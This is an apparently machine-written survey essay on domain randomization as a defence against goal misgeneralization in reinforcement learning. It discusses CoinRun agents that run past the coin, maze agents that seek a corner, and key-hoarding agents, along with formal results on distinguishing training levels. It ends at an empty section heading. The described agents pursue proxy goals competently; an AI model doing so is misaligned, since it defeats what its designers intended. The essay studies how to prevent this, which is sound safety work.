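# Domain randomization as a way to settle an agent's goal without predicting its failures, and the choice of what to randomize

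## Domain randomization and goals that training leaves open

Domain randomization trains a machine-learning system in many artificial environments whose properties a program sets at random. The designer chooses which properties vary and by how much, and the system has to do well across all these environments. Roboticists adopted the method so that skills learned in a simulator would carry over to real machines. AI safety researchers care about it because a system trained in one narrow kind of environment can earn full reward there while learning to pursue the wrong goal. Enough random variation might prevent this without anyone having to predict the wrong goal.

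Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent, a program that observes its situation and acts in it, improves by trial and error. The agent's policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The agent receives numbers called rewards as it acts, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over one attempt. A level is one specific environment, such as a maze with a particular layout of walls or a simulated table with a particular amount of friction. A factor is any property that can differ between levels, such as friction, wall colour or the position of a coin.

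Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write the method down as a change in what training maximizes. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for policy parameters $\theta$ that give a high expected return $J(\theta, \xi)$ in an environment with properties $\xi$. Domain randomization draws $\xi$ from a distribution $p(\xi)$ and maximizes the average over the draws:

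$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right]$$

$p$ captures all the designer's choices about what varies. If a property never varies under $p$, relying on it does not lower a policy's score in this average, however badly the policy would do in a world where the property changed.

### From simulated hallways to generated games

The idea is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace it to 1995, when Nick Jakobi and others added random noise to a robot's sensors and motors during learning. Muratore and colleagues consider this arguably the first transfer from simulation to reality. In 1997, Jakobi proposed that even if a simulator is inaccurate and incomplete, controllers that perform reliably under enough noise will transfer to reality.

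The modern version came out of computer vision for robots. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone entirely in simulation to fly indoors without hitting things, using one ordinary camera. They built twelve hallways by hand in a 3D modelling program, kept three for evaluation, and randomized the wall textures, lighting and furniture in the other nine. Many of the resulting scenes looked nothing like a real corridor, but they reasoned that wider variation made the simulated scenes more likely to include the properties of the real world. The drone then flew about 164 metres in one university building with six collisions. A simpler controller, trained in the same simulator only to recognize a metre of free space ahead, had thirteen collisions over nearly the same distance.

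A side experiment in the same paper, perhaps a more telling one, found that variety helped more than realism. Sadeghi and Levine trained several networks to pick out free space in real photographs. The network trained on randomized hallways beat one trained on a realistic reconstruction of a hallway, even though some of the test photographs came from the same building as that hallway. Variety did not prevent every failure, though. The training hallways contained no reflective glass doors, and on one flight the drone mistook the reflection in such a door for more hallway and crashed into the door.

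Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used the same idea in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, under its current name. Their network took a picture of a table as input and output the coordinates of a particular object on it, such as a cone or a cube. They randomized the textures, lights, camera angle and clutter in every training picture, hoping that the real world would appear to the network as "just another variation". On real photographs the network was accurate to about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

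Tobin and colleagues gave the target object a random texture in each picture, so the network had to find it by size and shape rather than colour. Had the simulated cube always been red, "find the red thing" would have worked as well in training as "find the cube", and nobody could have told from the training error which one the network had learned. They also trained a version without clutter. Its average error on the real table was only slightly higher when the object was alone, at 1.5 centimetres instead of 1.3, but rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres when other objects were beside it. Leaving a factor out of training therefore did harm only where that factor mattered, and a test with the object alone would have given almost no warning.

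Roboticists sometimes state the hope behind domain randomization as a condition. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) gives it as $P_{DR}(\phi_{real}) > 0$, meaning that the randomized distribution assigns some probability to the real world's properties, $\phi_{real}$. The condition is about the world the agent will meet, not the mistakes it might make there. This makes the method appealing as a safety measure, because a designer who knows roughly how the world can differ from the simulator would seem to need no theory of how the agent will go wrong.

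Researchers who train agents on video games arrived at much the same technique because they worried about memorization. An agent would master ten levels of a game and fail at the eleventh. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game with procedurally generated levels, meaning that a program with random inputs creates them instead of a human designer. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them that kill on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. With one of the network designs tested, an agent trained on 100 levels solved about 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. An agent that trained on a new level in every attempt solved 98% of new levels.

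The same laboratory, OpenAI, then built fifteen more games of this sort and published the set as Procgen. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes how the generator controls each level's layout, its graphics, and where and when objects appear. Cobbe and colleagues argue that an agent can master such a game only if its policy is "robust across all axes of variation". Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on new ones. Procedural generation serves the same purpose here as domain randomization, with the level generator in the role of $p(\xi)$.

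According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), which describes a competition held on Procgen, the generator usually places objects uniformly over the valid locations, with occasional constraints particular to a game. In CoinRun, the coin's position is not one of the "axes of variation". Because Cobbe and Klimov's training and test levels came from the same generator, the coin was at the far right in both. An agent that had learned to run right and survive, and was indifferent to the coin, could have reached the same 98%.

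### How a correct reward can leave the goal open

An agent can end up with the wrong goal even when its reward is right. Sometimes the reward is wrong. In specification gaming, a designer rewards something slightly different from what she wants, and the agent finds a way to score without doing the job. CoinRun's reward does not have this flaw. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent receives the reward if and only if it collects the coin, which is exactly what the designer wants.

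Different goals can earn the same reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for learning systems in general. Suppose two settings of a network's parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both do well on the training data but behave differently on some other data. Since the training score doesn't separate them, which one training produces depends on the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm (their built-in tendency to arrive at some solutions sooner than others) and on accidents such as the random numbers the network starts from. In CoinRun, $\theta_1$ might head for the coin and $\theta_2$ for the right-hand end. As long as the coin is at that end, both collect the same reward for the same runs, so the algorithm has no error to correct. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper by the company Aligned AI named after the game, describes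 the training data as too limited to determine the intended goal, so that the system defaults to the simplest goal that fits.

The intended goal, here the coin, is what the designer wants and rewards. A proxy goal, here the right-hand end, is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The link between the two is a spurious correlation, which holds in training but may not hold in use. When an agent stays competent in new situations but uses that competence to pursue a proxy goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

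The clause about competence matters because an agent that breaks down is usually harmless compared with one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it could sometimes follow an expert partner, which might drop out partway through an attempt. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and achieved little. When they swapped the expert for a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected penalties, doing far worse than random movement would have.

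Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this distinction into a formal definition. They compare two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that it comes from something optimizing one of a range of possible reward functions, and the second is that it comes from a "device", a fixed table of responses. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment but the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second does. In a small grid world they could calculate both probabilities. A path that headed for the target's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path that wandered until it happened on a memorized route had a probability of 0.07. They note that these calculations are intractable in much larger environments, so in their games they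 inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour. "Goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent wants anything, a reservation Shah and colleagues also make about their definition.

### CoinRun, Maze, and Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues built their demonstrations by adapting Procgen and, unless they note otherwise, trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. This makes the demonstrations a hard test of the idea that variety produces the right goal.

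In CoinRun, the researchers trained the agent with the coin in its usual place, next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. They then moved the coin to a random accessible spot. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared gaps, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have, so it may still have been weakly drawn to it.

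"Go right" and "go to the wall" both explain the agent's runs, so Langosco and colleagues ran a further experiment to distinguish them. They made the end wall permeable, and on all 114 occasions when the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the training algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to those values. The policy, which chooses the agent's actions, and the critic had learned different proxies, which suggests that predicting the wrong goal exactly is hard. For CoinRun an exact prediction is unnecessary, because moving the coin around in training separates it from both the wall and the right-hand side, so a designer who suspected either proxy would choose the same remedy.

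The Maze experiment isolates the cause more cleanly because it removed variation in only one factor, the position of the cheese. In the original Procgen game, a mouse looks for cheese placed at random in a newly generated maze. Langosco and colleagues kept the maze generator and the reward but fixed the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they later placed it at random again, the agent made its way competently to the corner and ignored the cheese.

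They also tried a variant in which they put the target, a yellow diagonal line, at a random place in the maze, so the agent could not rely on its position. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek yellow things or lines, since both goals fitted the training equally well. Randomizing position separates the coin from the corner, but it did not settle the choice between colour and shape. Tobin and colleagues had settled that choice for their tabletop objects by randomizing the colours.

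In Keys and Chests, which Matthew Barnett suggested in 2019, an agent wanders through a maze containing keys and chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and an agent that grabbed every key it could find did very well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless to it. Occasionally it spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. Collecting keys was a means to the intended goal of opening chests, and even in training this proxy never matched the goal perfectly. Langosco and colleagues suspect that the agent learned it partly because keys turn up more often than rewards do. The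 factor that changed was the ratio of keys to chests, which is probably not the first thing a designer would think to randomize.

The levels in all three games were already procedurally generated in enormous numbers, so the agents could not rely on memorized routes. Their skills carried over to the test, as Procgen's designers had hoped, but their goals did not. In CoinRun, an agent could learn a great deal about jumping from a hundred thousand layouts with the coin at the right-hand end, but it could not learn whether the coin mattered. Langosco and colleagues write that "this diversity alone is insufficient to prevent goal misgeneralization" and that a different sort of diversity is needed. The failure did become rarer in CoinRun once some of the training levels had the coin elsewhere.

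### What has to be true for the goal to go wrong

Langosco and colleagues propose two preconditions for goal misgeneralization:

1. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities.
2. There must be some proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the new environment.

They regard both conditions as necessary but not sufficient, even together, because an agent that meets them may still learn the intended goal. Whether it learns the proxy instead depends on how easy the proxy is to learn. They expect an agent to be more likely to learn a proxy that rests on simpler features than the intended goal does, or that gives the agent something to aim at more often, as the keys did.

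The first precondition complicates the use of variety as a cure. An agent trained on only a handful of levels tends to memorize sequences of moves and fail in new levels. More variety makes the agent competent, but if the variety is in the wrong places, the agent can go from getting stuck to effectively pursuing a wrong goal. Randomization can remove the second precondition, but only if it varies the particular factor that ties the proxy to the goal.

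Someone who has watched the agent run past the coin, or who suspects that it might learn to go right, can easily put the coin in other places during training. Such a design is failure-targeted, meaning that it counters a particular proxy goal somebody already has in mind. A failure-agnostic design can be written down without knowing which proxy the agent would learn. The designer varies many things, perhaps everything the simulator allows, and hopes that the factor that matters is among them. Sadeghi and Levine's simulated hallways come close to this. They knew that real corridors would look different from theirs, but they did not need to know which visual quirk of the simulator the network would otherwise have relied on.

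Domain randomization has a real advantage if designers can use it without knowing which proxy an agent might learn, but there are signs that choosing what to randomize requires some of that knowledge. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* reports that roboticists generally do not know in advance which randomization will work best, and that they adjust it after seeing the robot fail in the real world. Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training data against goal misgeneralization, but they say the core difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity before the system is deployed. The designers of CoinRun wanted variety and had complete control of the level generator, yet they put the coin at the end of every level. They might not have known to move it without first suspecting that an agent could learn simply to run to the right.

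## What must vary and what must stay fixed

A training level can correct a wrong goal only if pursuing that goal there costs the agent some reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this observation into a definition. They write the intended goal and the proxy goal as two reward functions, $R$ and $\tilde{R}$. Let $V^R(\pi; \xi)$ be the return that a policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\xi$ under $R$. The level is non-distinguishing for this pair of goals if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

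$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi; \xi) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi; \xi)$$

A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy is not best for the intended goal. A constant $C \geq 0$ expresses how much is at stake. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the highest intended return.

The definition treats the two goals differently because training rewards only the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly without losing any reward.

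The table below shows how four ways of randomizing CoinRun affect two proxies, assuming that the coin is normally the only yellow object in the game.

| What varies between levels | An agent that goes right | An agent that heads for the yellow object |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, enemies, background textures | Collects the coin in every level | Collects the coin in every level |
| The same, plus the coin's position | Misses the coin in some levels | Collects the coin in every level |
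| The same as in the top row, plus the coin's colour | Collects the coin in every level | Can miss the coin in some levels |
| All of these | Misses the coin in some levels | Can miss the coin in some levels |

Moving the coin does not make every level distinguishing. If the coin lies in a tunnel the agent must pass through, an agent that only goes right will still collect it. In their version of the cheese maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise describe levels with the cheese away from the corner as distinguishing only "in most cases".

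In a level with a red coin and nothing yellow, every policy earns the same reward under the proxy, including one that stands still. The level counts as distinguishing, but an agent that had learned to chase yellow things might still pick up the coin because there is nothing else to pursue. Adding a yellow gem elsewhere in the level, as Langosco and colleagues did when they tested their maze agent, would force the agent to choose between the two.

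In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call the situation in the table's top row goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde{U}$ if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution available for training. Suppose that training may produce any agent that acts optimally under all those distributions, and that under some other distribution every optimal policy for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly by $U$. Their lemma shows that training may then produce an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ under that other distribution. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ is one of the agents that training may produce.

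The inductive biases of real training can happen to favour the intended goal, so an agent may still learn it. But the lemma shows that the training levels alone cannot guarantee this while the ambiguity remains.

Sometimes no choice of levels removes the ambiguity. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI system that learns from a human engineer's answers to judge whether code is correct. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" agree on all code that the engineer judges accurately. They differ on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and there the engineer's feedback would reward the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a designer can train in distinguishing levels once they have been identified, and that the reward there reliably favours the intended goal. They do not assume that anyone knows the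 proxy beforehand.

### Two theorems about interventions

*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a causal account of domain randomization that explains more exactly which changes are safe and which are informative. It treats randomizing a factor as an intervention, which in causal inference means setting a variable from outside instead of leaving it to its usual causes. If a program randomizes a table's colour and the reward stays the same, a learner has evidence that the reward does not depend on the colour.

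Their identifiability theorem assumes that the reward is a linear function of some of the environment's state variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, plus Gaussian noise. If training includes an intervention on every $X_i$, the direct causes of the reward are identifiable, meaning that only one set of causes fits the data.

Mozifian and colleagues take this result from *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), a statistics paper that also gives a procedure for finding the causes. The procedure fits a linear prediction of the target from each subset of the variables and tests whether the same fit holds in every environment. It discards the subsets that fail and reports the variables common to all the subsets that pass. CoinRun loosely illustrates the test. The agent's closeness to the right-hand wall predicts reward perfectly when the coin is at the wall, but much less well when the coin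 is elsewhere. Contact with the coin predicts reward equally well in both environments.

If the test has an error rate of $\alpha$, the procedure avoids identifying a false cause with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. It identifies no causes when all the data come from a single environment, and can identify more as the kinds of environment increase. The data must be sorted by environment, and no intervention may change how the target responds to its causes. The user doesn't need to know which variable an intervention changed or suspect any particular false cause.

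The validity theorem of Mozifian and colleagues concerns what randomization must keep fixed. They call an intervention valid if it improves generalization, and argue that every intervention is valid if the resulting environment is bisimilar to the original. Two environments are bisimilar if their states can be matched so that, for every action, matched states give the same reward and lead to other matched states with the same probabilities. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the example of a robot that washes dishes. The positions of the dishes and the dirt on them matter to the task but the wallpaper does not, so a kitchen with new wallpaper is bisimilar to the old one.

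Such changes need not be realistic. Mozifian and colleagues deliberately used textures that the robot would never meet, because they argue that the variation itself matters more than realism. They warn against changes that interfere with the task. If a robot arm has to reach a red target, recolouring the target makes the image inconsistent with the reward. If the arm has to reach a target of any colour, the same recolouring is harmless and probably useful. Whether a factor may vary therefore depends on what the designer wants, which cannot be determined from the image alone.

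The validity theorem is narrow, since Mozifian and colleagues consider only changes in how the simulator renders a scene or changes to the rendered image. They mention varying mass and friction, but these alter the dynamics, so the resulting environment is generally not bisimilar to the original. The proof also establishes less than the theorem states. It shows that a bisimilar change leaves the relevant features intact, which is a reason to expect no harm from the change, but it doesn't show an improvement. Mozifian and colleagues themselves say in their introduction that randomizing irrelevant factors can make a robot perform worse in the real world.

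More importantly for CoinRun, the theorem does not cover moving the coin. A level with the coin on a ledge halfway along is not bisimilar to one with the coin at the end, because the same moves earn different rewards. Redrawing the scene cannot separate "reach the coin" from "go right" while the coin stays at the end, though it could separate "reach the coin" from "reach the yellow object". To rule out a proxy based on position, the designer has to change where the reward is available. The level can differ a great deal in other ways too, as long as touching the coin still earns the reward.

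### Why identifying the causes does not settle the goal

Even a perfect list of the reward's causes would not rule out the agents that run to the right or hoard keys. Zhang and colleagues, whose work supplies part of the validity theorem's proof, show that an agent needs to attend to more than the reward's direct causes. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the present reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities. The right features for an agent are therefore all the reward's causal ancestors, which include the causes of its direct causes.

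In Keys and Chests, the number of keys an agent carries is a causal ancestor of reward, because keys open chests. In CoinRun, the agent's horizontal position is also an ancestor of reward, because the agent has to be where the coin is to touch it. The agent that hoards keys and the agent that runs to the right are both responding to real causes of reward, but in the wrong way. The CoinRun agent also neglects another cause, the coin's position. Sorting features only into relevant and irrelevant would not reveal a problem with attending to the number of keys or the agent's position.

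The assumption of linearity fails here too. The agent touches the coin when their positions coincide, and no linear function of the two positions expresses that.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also works very differently from the statistical procedure behind the identifiability theorem. That procedure needs named variables and has to search through their subsets, and thirty variables have more than a billion subsets. A network that learns from pixels starts without named variables. Its training algorithm averages the reward over a batch of levels, without recording which intervention produced which level, and yields a policy that scores well enough but may not be optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can still pursue the proxy if levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare.

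Besides randomizing, Mozifian and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the network for representing a scene the same way when only irrelevant details differ, and they report that this improved transfer. Evidence from image classification is less encouraging. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, point to a careful comparison in which none of the methods designed to find invariant features consistently beat ordinary training when tested on unfamiliar data. They also note that the proof for the best-known of these methods holds only under restrictive conditions, such as linearity and access to many environments.

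### When the same data fit the opposite account

Randomization has an advantage over passive learning because the designer intervenes. Without intervention, a learner may be unable to tell which features of its data are invariant, meaning that they cause the label directly and have the same relation to it in every environment, and which are spurious. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves this for data mixed together from several environments with no record of which example came from which. For any such mixture, a different process could have generated exactly the same data with at least one of the spurious features being invariant.

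Their example has a label and two features, each either 0 or 1. Suppose $X_1$ causes the label and matches it 75% of the time in each of two environments. $X_2$ is a copy of the label that is correct 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In an equal mixture of the two environments, $X_2$ matches the label 85% of the time, and both features match it $0.75 \times 0.85 = 63.75\%$ of the time.

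Now let $X_2$ be the cause, with the label matching it 85% of the time in both environments, and let $X_1$ copy the label correctly 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The pooled data has exactly the same distribution as before. More pooled data would not help a learner decide which feature is the cause, but knowing which examples came from the same environment would.

Lin and colleagues tested the point with red and green images of handwritten digits. The label depended on the digit's shape in one dataset and on its colour in the other. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

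| Training method | Test accuracy when shape matters | Test accuracy when colour matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environments inferred from a trained model's behaviour | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant training with the true environments given | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The method in the middle row comes from Creager and colleagues. They train an ordinary model, then split the examples into two groups so that the features this model uses predict the label as differently as possible between them. They then train again to find features that work equally well in both groups. This succeeds when the ordinary model has picked up the wrong feature and backfires when it has picked up the right one, as Creager and colleagues acknowledge. The ideal split puts examples whose label agrees with the spurious feature in one group and the rest in the other. Finding it requires knowing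 beforehand either the spurious feature or a model that relies on it.

A designer who controls the environment can get around the impossibility result. If she gives each digit a random colour, colour stops predicting the label, and ordinary training on the mixture is enough to show that colour is useless. But her decision to randomize colour and not shape supplies the information that the mixed data lack. If the label depended on colour, the same randomization would destroy the feature that mattered. She needs to know which feature the task is about, but not which of the two a network would have preferred.

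### Choosing environments to pin down a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent that acts well and tries to work out which reward function it is maximizing. Langosco and colleagues cite this field as a precedent because there, too, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens if the observer can choose the environments. In one of their mazes, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps another square $y$ carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Rearranging the walls resolves the ambiguity. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that $y$ is rewarding, and in another, the agent goes to $y$ instead of $x$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away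 and $y$ is at most 4.

Amin and Singh separate two reasons why a reward may be impossible to identify. The first is that some rewards express the same goal. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes what an agent should do in any environment. The second reason, which is the one that matters, is experimental. Two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but the observer has not yet watched the agent there.

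If the observer can make any action lead to any state, experimental ambiguity disappears quickly. The observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keeps the preferred states until only the best remains. The observer finds the worst state the same way, keeping the rejected states instead. Then the agent chooses between each remaining state and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1 - \alpha$. By adjusting $\alpha$ until the agent is indifferent, the observer learns how much the agent values that state. With $d$ states and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the whole procedure takes on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ experiments and requires no initial guess about what the agent wants.

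Real experimenters have less power, and Amin and Singh also consider an observer who must choose from a fixed set of environments. Their algorithm picks informative environments almost as efficiently as possible, but if no environment in the set distinguishes two rewards, the ambiguity remains. CoinRun's level generator was such a set, and no selection of its levels could have distinguished a reward for reaching the coin from a reward for reaching the right-hand end.

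In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) calculate how much of an agent's reward function remains undetermined when its behaviour is observed in only one environment. They study agents that choose better actions more often but still act somewhat randomly. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each state sum to one, so the agent's behaviour supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ undetermined. More observations in the same environment do not help, but also observing the agent in a second environment whose dynamics differ enough determines the reward up to a constant.

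These results suggest that a designer can eliminate wrong goals without naming them, but they only partly carry over to training. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent already has a reward, and the observer assumes that it maximizes the same one in every environment. A network in training has no such fixed goal. It could behave exactly like an agent that seeks the coin in the training levels and still do something else in a level unlike any of them. The theorems also take the set of states as given. If the description of a state left out the coin's colour, "reach the coin" and "reach the yellow object" could not be expressed as different rewards.

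### Knowledge of the goal, of deployment and of the failure

A designer deciding what to randomize could draw on three kinds of knowledge:

- Knowledge of the goal is knowledge of what the reward depends on. In CoinRun, touching the coin counts as success wherever the coin is.
- Knowledge of deployment is knowledge of what will differ when the agent is in use, for example that coins will turn up in the middle of levels.
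- Knowledge of the failure is knowledge of which proxy the agent would otherwise learn, such as going right.

A simple argument suggests that a designer does not need to know in advance how the agent will fail. Suppose that every level that can occur in deployment can also occur in training, with a correct reward. If pursuing a given proxy would lose reward on some deployment level, that level is distinguishing, and it can also occur in training. If pursuing the proxy would lose no reward on any deployment level, it does no harm there. The designer therefore does not have to identify the proxy, but she does need to know how deployment can vary, and to know the goal well enough to reward the right thing in each case.

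This is a good argument, but it assumes that training finds a policy that is best in every level, including rare ones. In practice, a designer would have to make distinguishing levels common enough or use a method that finds the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for the second approach.

The main objection is that nobody can list everything that might vary. Sadeghi and Levine randomized a great deal in their simulated hallways but left out glass doors. A list can also include all the right objects and miss a relation between them, such as the ratio of keys to chests. Since any level has indefinitely many describable properties, a designer must choose which ones to list. She will often add one because she suspects the agent might rely on it, and she is then still guessing how the agent will fail.

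A defender of the method can reply that a designer could arrive at the same additions by asking questions about the goal, such as "Would it still count as success if the coin were somewhere else?", which require no theory of how networks learn. People often answer such questions well when they see a concrete case, even if they would not have thought of the case themselves. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a procedure by He and Dragan that makes use of this. A person writes a reward function, the system looks for an unusual environment in which that reward fails, and the person then revises it. But someone or something still has to generate the cases, and there are far too many possible questions to ask them all.

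CoinRun is weaker evidence for the objection than it may seem. Its designers never moved the coin, but they were building a benchmark in which the coin stayed in the same place in the test levels too, so they had no reason to expect it to be elsewhere. That expectation would have come from knowledge of deployment. Someone who had planned for coins in other places could have avoided the problem without imagining an agent that ran past one.

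The theorems suggest that some of the three kinds of knowledge matter more than others. Knowledge of the goal seems essential. Lin and colleagues show that mixed data is not enough to identify which features are invariant, and a designer cannot use the validity theorem without knowing which changes preserve the reward. Knowledge of deployment can be fairly coarse. According to Mozifian and colleagues, it is enough to know that texture will vary, without knowing which textures will occur. The designer still needs some knowledge of deployment, because by Friedl and colleagues' lemma, any ambiguity that remains in training may become a wrong goal outside it.

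Neither the identifiability theorem nor Amin and Singh's algorithm requires knowledge of the failure. That knowledge becomes necessary in the work of Creager and colleagues, where the data are fixed and nobody can intervene. To that extent, the formal results support a designer who intervenes without trying to predict failures. But they all start from a list of variables, states or possible levels that somebody has already drawn up, and none provides a way to notice that the ratio of keys to chests belongs on it.

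## Choosing the factors to randomize

Someone randomizing an environment has to decide which properties to vary. She can draw on her understanding of the task, measurements of the place where the agent will work, the settings her simulator offers, or the ways earlier agents failed. Most real lists of properties probably mix all four. The source of each property matters a great deal in judging whether randomization can settle the agent's goal without anyone predicting its failures.

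### Two generators written without a wrong goal in mind

Cobbe and colleagues write that CoinRun's level generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. They wanted a mixture of easy and hard levels because it acts as a curriculum. These factors all teach or test skill at getting through a level. They chose the factors carefully, but weren't considering that an agent might learn the wrong goal, and they left out the coin's position, which later mattered.

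They also tried two forms of randomization that require almost no list of factors. One covers random rectangles of the image with random colours, and the other replaces some of the agent's moves with random ones. Both helped agents trained on 500 levels do better on new levels, and the random moves helped more. But neither method moves the coin, so the agent still has no reason to seek the coin instead of the right-hand end.

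In Maze, by contrast, the ordinary generator already randomized the factor that mattered, the position of the cheese, presumably because the task is to search for it.

CoinRun-Platforms, another game in Cobbe and colleagues' paper, is a closer comparison because the same people designed it. The generator scatters several coins at random across the platforms of a larger level. The agent earns a point for each coin and nine more for collecting them all, so it has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. An agent that only ran right would leave coins behind, so scattering the coins also happened to rule out the proxy that later made CoinRun famous. It did not rule out every proxy, because an agent that visited every reachable spot would collect all the coins without paying any attention to them.

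A generic list of randomized factors can cover a proxy that the designer didn't foresee, as in Maze, but even a generous list can miss the factor that matters, as in CoinRun. These two games don't show how often a generic list succeeds, because they aren't a fair sample. Langosco and colleagues were looking for environments in which the goal would go wrong, and they altered Maze because the ordinary game would have made a poor demonstration. A fair estimate would need many generators, picked before anyone knew which of them would produce a wrong goal, and it would still cover only the proxies that somebody thought to look for.

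A designer can look for factors to randomize among the features of a game that follow convention, without any theory of what an agent will learn. For example, CoinRun imitates platform games such as *Sonic*, in which the player runs from left to right and finishes at the end. The coin's position may have followed from this convention before anyone thought of it as a choice.

### Physical knowledge and the simulator's menu

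Roboticists usually begin with physics. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its robot simulator, lists friction, mass, gravity and armature (the extra inertia that a motor adds to a joint) among the physical factors to randomize, and texture, material and lighting among the visual ones. It explains that such properties may be hard to estimate accurately or may change over time in the real world. To choose factors this way, the designer has to know what she is unsure of about deployment. If she can't measure the friction of a floor, she can vary it without predicting how a policy would exploit the wrong value.

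The software also affects which factors are randomized, because people tend to vary what is easy to vary. In NVIDIA's simulator, a user can change lighting and most physical parameters while the simulation runs, but has to set an object's scale before it starts. The user can also swap objects of the same class, so that a robot picks up a cup in one copy of the scene and a glass in another. *Isaac Lab* recommends this as a way to make a policy cope with different shapes while it pursues the same objective. It is one of the few options that bear directly on the goal, since a robot trained only on cups could have learned to seek handles. The simulator can also adjust the ranges of variation automatically as the agent improves, but a person still has to choose which factors to vary.

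The person who writes the task usually decides what counts as the target and where it is. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, trained a robot arm in simulation to reach a point above a table, push a block to a given spot, and tilt a plate so that an object slid to a given spot. For pushing, they randomized 67 simulator parameters, including masses, friction, controller settings, delays and noise. They also varied the goal's position in the reaching and pushing tasks, but treated this as part of the task rather than as a simulator parameter.

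The sliding task used the same goal position in training and testing, to make learning easier. The reward therefore could not distinguish "slide the object to the goal" from "slide the object to this part of the plate", and randomizing masses and friction coefficients could not change that. The policy did receive the object's position relative to the goal, which may have favoured the intended reading. The fixed goal did no harm in this experiment because the test used the same one. But the ambiguity is the same as in CoinRun, and nobody reading the list of randomized parameters would notice it.

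### Trial and error against the real robot

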